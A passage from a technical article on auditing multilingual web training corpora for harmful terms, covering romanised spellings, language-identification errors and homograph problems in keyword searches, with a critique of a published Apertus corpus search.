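If the apostrophe can also be curly, there are nine spellings, since no normalisation form merges straight and curly apostrophes. Writers nearly always romanise the second word, "кислота", as "kislota", so the phrase in its dictionary form also has six spellings with a straight apostrophe. Each of the other four case forms has at least six as well, so a list that covers all five needs 30 strings, or 42 if writers may spell the two й's in the instrumental "синильной кислотой" differently from each other.

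A phrase whose words have v₁, v₂, … spellings can be spelled in v₁ × v₂ × … ways. At 2.8 spellings per word, a two-word phrase has about eight spellings, and a list of 1,000 such phrases grows to nearly 8,000. At the 0.09 seconds per phrase query reported for the German FineWeb2 index, that many queries take only about 12 minutes, but somebody has to check what the extra queries return.

In a byte index, searching for stems greatly reduces the number of queries needed. Two stems, "siniln" and "sinil'n", find all 42 strings that use a straight apostrophe, because the remaining variation is at the end of the word. Stems don't help with "idrokianio" and "ydrokyanio", which differ in the first letter.

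Words borrowed from English may vary less in spelling when romanised. The Hindi name for hydrogen cyanide comes from English, so someone who types it in Latin letters probably writes "hydrogen cyanide" or just "cyanide", which an English query finds. The ordinary Hindi word for poison, ज़हर, has no English spelling to copy and is written as zehar, zahar, zeher and jahar. Searches for hate speech and propaganda, which consist mostly of ordinary words, should therefore miss more romanised text than searches for chemical names.

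### How much romanised text the corpora hold

Filtered web corpora contain little romanised text. Benton and colleagues counted romanised sentences in two of these corpora, GlotCC and MADLAD-400. Google made MADLAD-400 from Common Crawl, and it comes in a "noisy" version and a more strictly filtered "clean" one.

| Language | MADLAD-400, noisy | MADLAD-400, clean | GlotCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 22.6 million | 1.2 million | 32,400 |
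| Telugu | 4.4 million | 269,100 | 16,100 |
| Malayalam | 3.5 million | 77,300 | 3,500 |
| Tamil | 3.4 million | 142,700 | 4,500 |
| Bengali | 1.3 million | 12,000 | 2,400 |
| Urdu | none | none | 84,600 |

MADLAD-400 has romanised text for seven Indian languages. Across all seven, the clean version has about 5% as many sentences as the noisy one, and for Bengali it has under 1%. The filters surely removed some junk, but Benton and colleagues point out that corpus builders also discard text whose language their software can't identify with confidence, and romanised text is especially hard to identify.

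Romanised text is also scarce in FineWeb2. Romanised Hindi, Arabic, Greek and Russian are absent from its 80 largest partitions, the smallest of which is 2.39 gigabytes. The Devanagari Hindi partition is 121 gigabytes, so the partition for romanised Hindi, if there is one, is at most 2% as large. Measured in characters, the limit is nearer 6%, because a Devanagari character takes three bytes and a Latin letter takes one.

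That is tiny compared with 83% of WhatsApp messages. Part of the difference must come from the kind of text, since people romanise more in private chats than on web pages. The rest may be text that the filters discarded or mislabelled. None of these counts covers the crawl before language identification, so they can't show how large each part is. The explanation matters for an audit because mislabelled text, unlike discarded text, can still reach the model, and a search of the romanised Hindi partition won't find it.

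Some developers now deliberately add romanised text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a corpus of English documents that a language model translated into Indian languages. Google's Gemma 4 then rewrote part of the translated text in Latin letters, for twelve languages. Because a model chose the spellings, they may be more regular than the ones people use. Each record keeps the identifier of its English source, so an auditor can search the English originals and follow the identifiers to the romanised copies without guessing spellings.

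### How far retrieval falls

An exact index can't match text across scripts, but systems that compare meanings might do better. Chari and colleagues tested this with BGE-M3, a widely used multilingual embedding model, which represents texts as vectors. They romanised Russian and Chinese queries with the rule-based program Uroman, then used them to search passages in the original script.

The share of relevant passages among the first 1,000 results fell from 90% to 66% for Russian and from 89% to 5.5% for Chinese. Ranking quality, measured by mean reciprocal rank, fell more, by 49% for Russian and 97% for Chinese. This measure gives a query 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to tenth place.

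An auditor has the reverse problem of using a query in the usual script to find romanised pages. The loss is probably similar in kind, but this experiment didn't measure it. Real romanised text could also be harder to match than these queries, because people vary their spelling while Uroman spells each word the same way every time.

Retraining the model on an even mix of original and romanised queries brought the share of passages found back to 89% for Russian and 68% for Chinese. The gain was smaller on a separate collection of news pages. For Russian, the figure there rose from 50% to 61% for romanised queries but fell from 75% to 64% for Cyrillic ones. An auditor who mostly searches in Cyrillic would be better off with the original model.

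### Generating the variants

The simplest remedy is a table that lists the Latin spellings people use for each letter. A program then generates every combination, as with the six forms of "синильная". The auditor searches for each variant, reads a few results, and drops those that mostly return unrelated text.

Searches for romanised words are less precise when the words are short. The Russian "яд" (poison) can be romanised as "yad", "jad" or "iad", but "jad" is also Polish for venom and Croatian for misery, so searching for it returns large numbers of pages in other languages. A longer term such as "sinilnaja kislota" (prussic acid) is unlikely to mean anything in another language. It is therefore often better to search for a short word only as part of a phrase.

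Rules also miss irregular spellings. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) compared five automatic romanisation schemes with the Latin forms that people use for names in Devanagari. The schemes reproduced between 0.8% and 4.5% of the names exactly, and on average about a third of the letters had to change. For an eight-letter name, that means two or three edits, which is at or beyond the limit of ordinary fuzzy matching. Names are a hard case because many have an established Latin form, such as "Delhi" for दिल्ली, which a scheme might write as "dillī". The rules should do better on ordinary words, which have no established form.

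A transliteration model learns the variants from examples instead. Benton and colleagues used a fairly simple one, which matches each word in a lexicon to its Latin spellings letter by letter and learns which letter pairs tend to follow which. For a new word, it produces the most likely spellings, each with a score. The researchers took the top eight, and an auditor could run all eight as queries.

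In their sample output, the models wrote साल ("year") as "saal" and "sal", and बंद ("closed") as "bund", "band" and "bnd". Searching for these spellings would also match the Spanish word for salt ("sal") and the English word "band". Spellings further down the list are less likely to be used for the original word, but they can still be common words in another language.

Programs also spell romanised text more uniformly than people do. In earlier work that Benton and colleagues cite, a language identifier trained on machine-romanised text correctly identified 96.0% of test sentences romanised by the same program and 80.4% of those romanised by people. Varying the spelling in the training text improved the results considerably. This is good evidence for searching with several spelling variants, but no one has measured how many human spellings the top eight variants cover in a corpus search.

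The data for training such models has the same weakness. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) presents about 1.78 million pairs of Hindi sentences but lists only about 15,000 with spellings from real users. A rule-based program supplied most of the rest.

### Matching by sound, or in a single script

A phonetic key is a short code for how a word sounds, and words with the same code count as matches. Soundex, an old method for English surnames, keeps the first letter and turns the next three consonants into digits, giving similar sounds such as "m" and "n" the same digit. All six spellings of "синильная" get the key S545, as do its other case forms, so a single query for that key replaces the whole list.

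The English words "smelling" and "sunlamp" also get S545, so searching for that key alone has very low precision. Searching for the phrase is much more precise, because few texts have an S545 word directly before one with the key K243, which stands for "kislota" and its case forms. Soundex also keeps the first letter of each word, so the three Greek spellings get different keys (I362, Y362 and U362). A key designed for Greek could match them, but then each language would need its own.

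The most thorough approach is to convert the whole corpus to Latin letters before indexing and run every query through the same program. This handles Serbian in both scripts and simplified and traditional Chinese, and it lets a Cyrillic query match romanised Russian. However, the program gives each word only one spelling, so if it produces "sinilnaya", a page with "sinilnaja" matches only if the search also uses fuzzy matching or a phonetic key.

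The loss of precision depends on the script. In pinyin without tone marks, 氰化氢 (hydrogen cyanide) becomes "qinghuaqing", and 清华青年 ("Tsinghua youth", after the university in Beijing) becomes "qinghuaqingnian", which contains the same string. A byte search for "qinghuaqing" would return pages that mention either one. Russian and Greek lose much less precision, because their letters stand for individual sounds and most words stay distinct.

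*One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) found that language models trained on text romanised with Uroman scored only 1.3% lower on average than models trained on the original scripts, even though many different words had become identical. This doesn't show that the loss is harmless for searches, because a search for a single name can't use the rest of the sentence to tell such words apart, as a model can.

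Converting romanised pages back into their original script would avoid these collisions, but it is error-prone. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) tried it on Bengali with fixed rules, which restored 2% to 14% of the texts exactly and got 14% to 21% of the characters wrong. If the errors were spread evenly, a ten-letter word would be restored correctly 9% to 22% of the time. In practice they probably cluster on the letters that romanisation merges, so some search terms would nearly always be restored correctly and others almost never.

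## Wrong language labels

Developers sort web text into partitions by language identification, which sometimes assigns the wrong label. An auditor who lists every spelling of a word can therefore still miss it by searching the wrong partition. In the recall accounting, these errors lower q_L, the chance that the auditor runs the right list over a document.

### How a program identifies a language

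Most programs that label web crawls by language rely on character n-grams, which are runs of n characters. For n = 3, "Blausäure" contains Bla, lau, aus, usä, säu, äur and ure. "Aus" also occurs in English words such as "because", while "säu" hardly occurs outside German.

FastText, the design behind GlotLID and several other identifiers, learns a vector for each n-gram from text whose language is known. To label a document, it averages the vectors of the document's n-grams and uses the average to compute a score z for each language. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

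p_L = e^(z_L) / Σ_K e^(z_K)

The sum runs over every language K that the program can recognise. The document gets the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence score. Because the probabilities add up to one, text in a language the program can't recognise still gets a label, often that of a closely related language.

Developers usually discard documents whose confidence is below a threshold. According to Penedo and colleagues, the multilingual corpus mC4 uses 0.7 for every language and CC-100 uses 0.5. Their own corpus, FineWeb2, has a separate threshold for each language. Its pipeline starts with the roughly 60% of Common Crawl documents that an older fastText model did not identify as English with a confidence of at least 0.65. GlotLID then assigns one of about 1,880 labels, which include separate ones for different scripts and some for common kinds of noise.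 If Med is the median confidence of all documents with a given label, and σ is the standard deviation, the threshold is:

max{ 0.3, min{ 0.9, Med − σ } }

A language with a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15 would therefore get a threshold of 0.8. Penedo and colleagues arrived at this rule by training small models on text filtered at different thresholds and comparing their benchmark scores. Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8. Swahili did best at around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili. The benchmark scores don't measure how many of those discarded pages were really in Swahili.

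### How accurate the labels are

Labels have their own precision and recall. The precision of the label "Slovak" is the share of documents with that label that are in Slovak, and its recall is the share of Slovak documents that have the label. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A label with 69% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 78%. The false positive rate is the share of documents in other languages that get the label by mistake. It equals FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of those documents that get the label and TN is the number that don't.

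*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language identifiers on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, which volunteers, mostly language researchers, had labelled by hand. It compared the results with those on cleaner collections such as FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences. The table shows average F1 scores for five of the eight, with the number of languages in brackets. In the last column, languages that an identifier doesn't support count as zero.

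| Identifier | FLORES+, supported languages | CommonLID, supported languages | CommonLID, all 109 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 (204) | 68.6 (96) | 60.4 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 (105) | 79.3 (68) | 49.5 |
| fastText (NLLB) | 92.2 (182) | 72.6 (74) | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 (193) | 68.0 (76) | 47.4 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 (49) | 43.5 (23) | 9.2 |

GlotLID's score drops by 28 points between clean sentences and web text. Some of the drop may be due to the different mix of languages, since CommonLID concentrates on languages that are underrepresented in other test sets. CLD2, an older program from Google, scores higher on the web text, but it supports 28 fewer of the languages, and the ones it leaves out are probably harder. On 76 languages that both support, with all the test sets combined, GlotLID scores 91.6 and CLD2 scores 84.7.

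The test is easier than labelling web text in general because three of the eight identifiers helped choose the documents that the volunteers labelled, so text that every identifier misses had little chance of being included. But the test also counts some errors that hardly matter for an audit, such as a mismatch between "Arabic" and "Egyptian Arabic". The volunteers disagreed about these labels too. Of the 2,043 lines that they gave two different labels, 1,218 had two labels for kinds of Arabic.

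F1 also depends heavily on which other languages are in the test. *AFROSCOPE* (Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2026) used only CommonLID's 25 African languages. GlotLID scored 94.3 on this subset. AfroLID, which recognises only African languages, scored 90.5, up from 43.5 when the test included other languages. Its score was probably higher because the subset has no Uzbek or Malay text for it to mistake for an African language. About 7% of the test sentences overlap with GlotLID's training data, which may have raised GlotLID's score.

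Large language models have not been a better alternative so far. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a sample of the combined test data, and it scored 70.3 over 1,351 languages, compared with 90.0 for GlotLID. The gap was only 1.7 points on the 76 more common languages. Newer models may do better, but cost would still be a problem. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) found that classifying short excerpts with Claude Sonnet 5 cost $3.42 per thousand documents. At that rate, classifying FineWeb2's 5 billion documents would cost about $17 million. Even at the raw token prices they give, without their software's overhead, it would cost over $2 million.

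### Why rare languages fill up with other text

A false positive rate that looks negligible in a test can ruin the partition of a rare language. Suppose that a crawl has N documents, of which T are in language L. If the label's recall is r and its false positive rate is f, its precision is:

precision = rT / ( rT + f(N − T) )

If a corpus has a billion documents and 100,000 of them are in language L, an identifier that finds them all but has a false positive rate of 0.1% will also label about a million documents in other languages as L, so its precision is only 9%. On a test set with 1,000 lines in each of 100 languages, the same identifier would label 99 lines incorrectly as L and 1,000 correctly, so its precision would be 91%.

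| False positive rate | Wrong documents | Right documents | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 91% |

GlotLID's average false positive rate in the combined tests was 0.1% for the 76 common languages and 0.006% for the 1,351 languages. The second figure would give the example a precision of about 62%. But an average over languages is a poor guide, because most mistakes are between closely related languages. Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, is easy to confuse with Spanish. The October 2026 crawl should have about 100 million Spanish pages, so if 0.1% of them were labeled "Asturian", the Asturian partition would contain 100,000 Spanish pages.

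Penedo and colleagues report that mislabeled documents sometimes make up more than 90% of a rare language's corpus. To reduce them, they listed words that are common in one language and uncommon in others. In about a third of roughly 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the listed words. For those languages, they removed the documents without listed words unless the web address indicated the language. In a manual check of three languages, precision rose by almost 30% for some.

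These errors make a Spanish search miss only one page in a thousand. Errors in the other direction matter much more. If a fifth of Asturian pages are labeled "Spanish", an auditor who runs the Asturian list only over the Asturian partition misses those pages.

### What people found when they read the partitions

Auditors usually check labels by reading a random sample from a partition. In the best-known audit, *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) took 100 examples from each of 205 corpora in five public datasets. According to a summary in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026), fewer than half the examples were correct for most language pairs in datasets of translated sentence pairs such as CCAligned and WikiMatrix, and none were correct for some pairs.

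Newer corpora label large languages much more accurately. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, checked HPLT v2, a corpus from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive in 193 languages. They read 200 documents for each of 22 languages, or 600 for Russian. In 19 of the languages, at least 97% of the documents had the right label. The exceptions were Norwegian Nynorsk (93%), Scottish Gaelic (89%) and Asturian (69%). These are small languages that share a country with a large relative or, for Gaelic, with English. Most of the mislabelled documents in the Asturian sample were in Spanish or other minority languages of Spain. The researchers could check only languages they speak, so most of the 193 remain unchecked.

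Labels are far less accurate for Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland with several competing spelling systems. Signoroni and Rychlý had a native speaker read 100 examples from each of several corpora. In the sample from HPLT 3.0, a later release, only 12 were correct, and most of the rest were in related languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, so perhaps 110,000 to 320,000 of the 1.6 million Lombard entries in HPLT 3.0 are usable Lombard text. The sample from CulturaX, another web corpus, contained no text in the wrong language, but 93% of it was boilerplate, nearly all short Wikipedia articles written by bots.

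Slovak, with five million speakers, is between these extremes. Šuppa and colleagues examined FineWeb2's Slovak partition, which has 26.5 million documents. Three other identifiers had already labelled the same documents, and at least one of them disagreed with the label "Slovak" on 3.12%, or about 826,000. Disagreement alone doesn't show which program is right. A language model with search tools then wrote rules to pick out suspicious documents, and a native speaker judged samples without knowing which rule had selected them:

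| Rule | Documents selected | Defective in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Czech text labelled as Slovak | about 32,000 (0.12%) | 9 of 17 |
| Czech and Slovak mixed | about 45,000 (0.17%) | 17 of 21 |
| Random selection | – | 2 of 25 |

The speaker also counted useless text as defective, so these counts include more than wrong labels. They are still consistent with the HPLT audit, where all 200 Slovak documents had the right label. If 0.3% of a partition were Czech, a sample of 200 would contain 0.6 Czech documents on average.

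All these audits measure the precision of labels, but an auditor searching for a language needs to know their recall. Suppose 10,000 Asturian pages are among 100 million pages labeled Spanish. A sample of 200 of those pages would have only a 2% chance of including any Asturian, so the audit would probably miss the error.

In *KréyoLID*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025) measured recall, which is rarely done. They mixed 200 Wikipedia articles in French Guianese Creole with 9,800 in French, and GlotLID correctly labeled 91% of the Creole articles. GlotLID's training data includes text from Wikipedia, so its recall on Creole forums and blogs is probably lower.

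An identifier may miss the pages an auditor most wants to find. For many small languages, the only text available to train an identifier is religious. Kwon and colleagues found that religious texts, mostly Bible translations, make up 73% of GlotLID's African-language training sentences. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that GlotLID is biased towards religious text when it classifies web pages. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 partitions, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, though this is partly because some of these languages have little else online. A forum thread about poison reads very differently from the Bible, so it is probably more likely than the average page to get the wrong label or a low confidence score.

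### Romanised and mixed-language text

Romanised text loses the script, which is the easiest clue to its language. This matters especially for Hindi and Urdu, which are very similar in speech but use different scripts. Benton and colleagues point out that some words have the same Latin spelling in both, and that there is relatively little research on identifying romanised languages. The labels can be arbitrary. MADLAD-400 has no text labelled as romanised Urdu, while GlotCC has more text labelled as romanised Urdu than as romanised Hindi. Some of the text with one label is probably in the other language. An auditor should therefore treat romanised Hindi and Urdu as one partition and run both languages' lists over it.

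Mixed-language documents are a separate problem because a single label can't describe them. Burchell and colleagues ran a second identifier on each segment of the HPLT v2 documents. About 81.5% of segments matched their document's label, up from 58.6% in the corpus's first version. Some of the remaining 18.5% are mistakes by the second identifier, which has less text to work with, and others are quotations, menus and passages that are in another language. A search that selects documents by label would miss any relevant text in those segments when looking for content in their language.

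CommonLID provides little evidence on mixed-language text. It excludes most lines that a program identified as English, so lines that mix English with another language are probably rare in the test. When a line mixes languages and none is dominant, the test includes a copy for each label that volunteers gave the line. An identifier that gives one label per line will therefore mislabel at least one copy.

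### Foreign text in English corpora

Giving each page a single language label also lets text in other languages into English corpora. A forum page with English menus and a few German posts can reach 0.65 confidence for English and end up in FineWeb, where people are unlikely to search for German words such as "Blausäure". About a quarter of the pages in a recent crawl contain English together with another language, so this could affect many pages.

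In 2022, Blevins and Zettlemoyer drew attention to non-English text in the training data of English language models. Šuppa and colleagues cite their study for the point that even contamination below 1% amounts to hundreds of millions of tokens. Today's corpora are larger, but there seems to be no newer count of their non-English text. As an illustration, if 0.5% of Dolma v1.7 were not in English, that would be 13 billion tokens.

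English text also turns up in other languages' partitions. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found many English lines in documents that identifiers had assigned to other languages, so they filtered them out. An English query run over a Slovak partition can therefore return results and falsely appear to work in Slovak.

### Text that the model never saw

Mislabelled text matters to an audit of a model's data only if developers keep it for training, and FineWeb2's filters discard some of it. The label determines which word splitter, stop words and quality thresholds apply to a document. To stay in the corpus, a document must contain at least two of the stop words for its assigned language. A Turkish page labelled Finnish would probably fail this test, but a Czech page labelled Slovak would easily pass because the two languages share many short words, such as "a" (and) and "na" (on). The labelling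 errors that remain after filtering are therefore probably mostly between closely related languages.

Dent and colleagues show how much the filters can discard. They searched FineWeb2's rejected documents for words distinctive of each French-based creole and accepted documents with at least five of them. They found 351,000 candidates for Haitian Creole among the rejected documents, compared with 222,800 among those FineWeb2 kept. For the creole of the Lesser Antilles, the figures were 7,400 and 900. One researcher judged most of the candidates to be in the right language or a closely related creole. FineWeb2 can reject documents for reasons other than low confidence, so these figures don't measure wrong labels alone.

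If the Haitian candidates are genuine, FineWeb2's filters removed about 61% of its usable Haitian Creole documents. Searching FineWeb2 is then a fair way to study Apertus, which was trained on it, but a poor way to estimate what a developer with looser filters would have collected. FineWeb2's publishers released the corpus as it was before filtering, so an auditor can search both versions and compare the results.

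### How one wrong label affects the whole search

A label often decides several later steps of an audit, so a single mistake can cause a chain of errors:

- The document goes into the wrong partition, so a search limited to its real language never reaches it.
- If the index has a separate analyzer for each language, the wrong one splits words and cuts off endings. Even the right query may then fail to match.
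- The auditor runs the query list for the labelled language, which may use a different word.
- If the audit translates documents into English first, the translation program may start from the wrong source language and mistranslate the name.

How much a wrong label matters depends on how similar the two languages are. Hydrogen cyanide is "kyanovodík" in both Czech and Slovak, so the Slovak list still finds a Czech page mislabeled as Slovak. It is "cijanovodonik" in Serbian and "cijanovodik" in Croatian, so an exact search with the Croatian list misses a Serbian page mislabeled as Croatian. The names differ by two letters, so a fuzzy search would find the page, as would a byte search for "cijanovod". Spanish "cianuro de hidrógeno" and Asturian "cianuru d'hidróxenu" differ in both main words. Even closely related languages may use completely different words for a slur or a slogan.

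The worst case is text labelled as an unrelated language. If a page of romanised Hindi is labelled as a French-based creole, the terms on the creole list are unlikely to match it, and a creole-to-English translation would probably be nonsense. The stop-word test should remove many such pages, but a page needs only two stop words to pass, and a long page can contain two by chance.

### Searching without regard to labels

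The auditor can avoid most of this by running every query list over every partition. A byte index such as infini-gram mini can be searched without language labels. Searching for 50 terms in each of 100 languages takes 5,000 queries. At 0.09 seconds each, as on the German FineWeb2 index, they would take about eight minutes on a single index. If each of FineWeb2's 1,868 partitions had its own index, there would be 9.3 million queries, which would take almost ten days at that speed. Most partitions are tiny, so the real time would be much shorter.

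This removes the need to rely on language labels when choosing a partition and a list. It can't restore word endings that the wrong analyzer has cut off, and it doesn't help with languages for which the auditor has no list.

Running one language's word list over text in other languages lowers precision because it also returns homographs. "Gift" means poison in German, so a German list that includes it will return English pages about presents. The problem is worse for languages with few pages in the corpus. If a word on one of their lists also occurs in one in a thousand English pages, the English results will outnumber the correct ones many times over.

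Requiring several words from the same language is one way to filter the results. Dent and colleagues tested this as a method of language identification, using their mix of Creole and French articles. A document counted as Creole if it contained at least a set number of different words from their Creole list:

| Words required | Creole articles found, of 200 | French articles wrongly included, of 9,800 | Precision |
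|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | 1,068 | 16% |
| 3 | 176 | 38 | 82% |
| 5 | 158 | 4 | 98% |
| 10 | 118 | 0 | 100% |
| 15 | 44 | 0 | 100% |

Precision would be much lower on the web, where Creole makes up far less than 2% of documents. If the rate of 4 errors in 9,800 held for the roughly 120 million French pages in a crawl of 2.6 billion, the five-word filter would let in about 49,000 of them. When Dent and colleagues ran their lists over such a crawl, the look-alikes included Catalan, romanised Hindi and English with stray spaces between letters. Each run took 2 to 4.5 hours on 288 processor cores, so trying several thresholds is practical.

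An auditor can apply the same check to search results instead of the whole crawl. For "Gift", she could keep only pages that also contain, say, three common German words such as "und" (and) and "nicht" (not). She doesn't need the check for a long, specific name such as "Cyanwasserstoff". It will discard some short posts and mixed-language pages, so it makes sense only for ambiguous terms.

If a corpus records several language guesses per document, the auditor can also run each list over every document that has the list's language among its likely labels. The release of Slovak FineWeb2 that Šuppa and colleagues used includes GlotLID's other guesses, so an auditor could run the Czech list over Slovak documents for which Czech was a strong second guess. This should match fewer homographs than searching the whole corpus, but it misses documents whose correct language isn't among the guesses.

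Better language identifiers will reduce the problem slowly. Kwon and colleagues added a second step that compares only easily confused languages, which raised F1 on those languages by 1.57 points. Even a perfect identifier would have to give a mixed-language page either one label or several, and the auditor would still need a query list for each language.

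## Query lists in other languages

In 2025, Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched the Apertus index with word lists in thirteen languages, probably the widest published search of a training corpus. Their counts are good evidence that English queries miss relevant text, but some are badly wrong because a word list for one language can match ordinary words in another.

### The Apertus search

The search used three lists. The first was the slur lexicon Weaponized Words, which covers 137 languages. The second was a list of obscene words in 28 languages, which the picture agency Shutterstock first compiled and the builders of C4 used to clean their corpus. The third was the list of 17 chemicals, which the researchers picked from a book on chemical warfare agents. It includes both weapons and common industrial chemicals such as glycerine and nitric acid. They searched for the chemicals in English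 and seven other languages spoken in Switzerland.

| Language | Slur terms | Slur hits (millions) | Obscene terms | Obscene hits (millions) | Chemical hits (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 592 | 1,245.8 | 403 | 661.6 | 2.96 |
| German | 31 | 9.9 | 66 | 14.9 | 0.58 |
| French | 44 | 16.8 | 91 | 202.5 | 0.12 |
| Italian | 21 | 1.6 | 168 | 18.5 | 0.23 |
| Spanish | – | – | – | – | 0.22 |
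| Portuguese | – | – | – | – | 0.22 |
| Dutch | – | – | – | – | 0.12 |
| Serbo-Croatian | – | – | – | – | 0.04 |
| Arabic | – | – | 38 | 1.7 | – |
| Esperanto | – | – | 37 | 3.1 | – |
| Filipino | – | – | 14 | 0.6 | – |
| Thai | – | – | 31 | 0.3 | – |
| Kabyle | – | – | 22 | 0.0001 | – |

The seven other languages account for 1.53 million chemical hits, or 34% of the total. The researchers give more weight to two rare names that they tie closely to chemical weapons, bromopicrin and methyldichloroarsine, than to common ones like hydrogen cyanide. Both rare names had substantial counts outside English, so the researchers conclude that developers have to check training data in many languages.

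### How far the counts can be trusted

The English slur list is 28 times as long as the Italian one, and the English part of the index, at 12,737 gigabytes, is much larger than any other. Altemir Marinas and colleagues give 634, 515 and 329 gigabytes for the German, French and Italian partitions they indexed earlier. Dividing the hits by the number of terms and the size of the text roughly corrects for these differences. This gives 165 hits per term per gigabyte for English, 232 for Italian, 504 for German and 741 for French, so English drops from first place to last.

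The corrected figures are no better for ranking the languages, because the Apertus index contains only part of those partitions and longer lists include more rare terms, which lower their average. The researchers also report that low-resource languages have less harmful content, as they expected, but the counts can't show this, since these languages also have less text and shorter query lists.

The paper also leaves unclear what was counted, since it describes its figures variously as documents containing at least one term, as hits and as occurrences. If the totals are sums of the hits for each term, a page with four listed words is counted four times. "Sex", "sexual" and "sexually" account for 251.9 million of the 661.6 million obscene hits in English and must often occur on the same page, so the number of pages could be far lower.

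Homographs cause a bigger error. Three strings, "con", "péter" and "bitte", account for 189.6 million of the 202.5 million obscene hits in French. All three are vulgar in French, but "con" is also the Spanish and Italian word for "with", and "bitte" is German for "please". ASCII folding turns "péter" into "peter", which matches the name Peter.

This matters because the French list seems not to have been limited to French pages. The paper lists a single index for the high-quality European part of FineWeb2, and the reported indexing time and speed imply that it holds about 870 million documents. Common Crawl has more pages in German than in French, about as many in Spanish, and many in other European languages, so French probably makes up at most a quarter of that index, or about 220 million pages. Elasticsearch counts a page once per query, however often the word occurs on it. French pages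 alone could therefore account for 189.6 million hits only if they contained, on average, almost one of these three words each. Most of the hits are much more likely to be ordinary Spanish, Italian and German pages.

Other counts fit this explanation. Italian, Spanish and Portuguese have nearly the same number of chemical hits, although Common Crawl has roughly twice as many pages in Spanish as in Italian or Portuguese. Once folding removes the accents, nitric acid is "acido nitrico" and glycerine is "glicerina" in all three languages, so lists in these languages would find many of the same pages in a combined index. German has the most chemical hits after English, perhaps because "Glycerin" is also the standard name on cosmetics labels worldwide.

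Esperanto, an invented language with very little text online, has almost twice as many hits for obscene words as Arabic. Nearly all the Esperanto hits come from "fik", "piĉo" and "fek". "Fik" is the Danish word for "got", and accent folding turns "piĉo" into "pico", which is Spanish for "beak" or "peak".

The paper lists the chemical names only in English and doesn't say whether anyone translated them. The near-identical Romance counts suggest that someone translated them and then ran each language's list over the combined index, since untranslated names would have given every language the same count. The researchers have published their code, which should show whether this is what happened.

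If the Italian, Spanish and Portuguese hits are all the same pages, the non-English total falls from 1.53 million to about 1.1 million, or 27% of all chemical hits. The finding about rare names is more robust because "bromopicrina" is unlikely to mean anything but the compound in any language. A page containing it almost certainly mentions the compound, even if a page counted as Spanish is really Italian. The search is therefore good evidence that such pages exist outside English, but not reliable evidence of how many there are in each language.

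An auditor can find most homographs before running a full search by comparing how often each term appears in its own language's partition and in every other partition, measured as a share of pages. The French term "con" would be far more common in Spanish than in French, which would show that its hits need a language filter. Wrong language labels add some noise, but not enough to hide a word as common as "con".

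### Making a list for another language

A good list starts from a short definition of each item, because a translator who sees only the English term may choose the wrong meaning. The auditor then collects the names that writers in the other language use for each item.

Wikidata, the free database linked to Wikipedia, is a convenient first source. It gives each concept a main name (its label) and alternative names (aliases) in many languages, so one lookup for hydrogen cyanide returns a large set of names. Volunteers add the names, so coverage is uneven. *COCOONBENCH* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds 200 test questions around entities that have usable names in some languages but none in English or Chinese.

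Official texts are more reliable for technical terms. The Chemical Weapons Convention has equally valid texts in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, and its annex lists hydrogen cyanide in all six. For nuclear terms, the International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a thesaurus in eight languages. These sources contain the terms diplomats and scientists use, and people on forums may use different ones.

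Machine translation can fill the gaps in other languages. A language model can also suggest older names, slang and inflected forms, though it sometimes invents them. If a name has no hits in a large corpus, it may be invented, or the analyzer may have failed to match it. A native speaker should then read some of the results for each term, ideally with a subject expert.

Here is what such a list might contain for hydrogen cyanide:

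| Language | Names |
|---|---|
| English | hydrogen cyanide, hydrocyanic acid, prussic acid |
| German | Cyanwasserstoff, Zyanwasserstoff, Blausäure |
| Russian | циановодород, цианистый водород, синильная кислота, цианистоводородная кислота |
| Chinese | 氰化氢, 氢氰酸; in traditional characters 氰化氫, 氫氰酸 |
| Hindi | हाइड्रोजन सायनाइड, हाइड्रोजन साइनाइड, हाइड्रोसायनिक अम्ल |
| Arabic | سيانيد الهيدروجين, حمض الهيدروسيانيك |

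Each of the four Russian names has five different singular forms, which makes 20 strings. Arabic writers attach short words such as "and", "with" and "for" to the front of the next word, so these three alone give each Arabic name at least four forms. The table then grows to 41 strings, not counting German plurals, typing variants and romanised spellings. In a byte index, the stem "цианист" matches two of the Russian names, but also "цианистый калий" (potassium cyanide).

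A list of 17 chemicals in 100 languages would have almost 12,000 entries, at about seven strings per chemical in each language. Running them all would take less than 20 minutes at the speed of phrase queries on the German FineWeb2 index. Reviewers who read 20 results per entry, at ten seconds each, would need about 650 hours, and the auditor would have to find readers for all 100 languages.

### Where translated terms fail

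Literal translation often fails for technical names. For sulfur mustard, another of the 17 chemicals, it would miss the common Russian name "иприт" and the French "ypérite", both from the Belgian town of Ypres, where the German army used it in 1917. German has "Senfgas" (mustard gas) but also "Lost", an abbreviation of two chemists' names. In lower case, it matches the English word "lost", so searching the corpus for it would be useless without a language filter.

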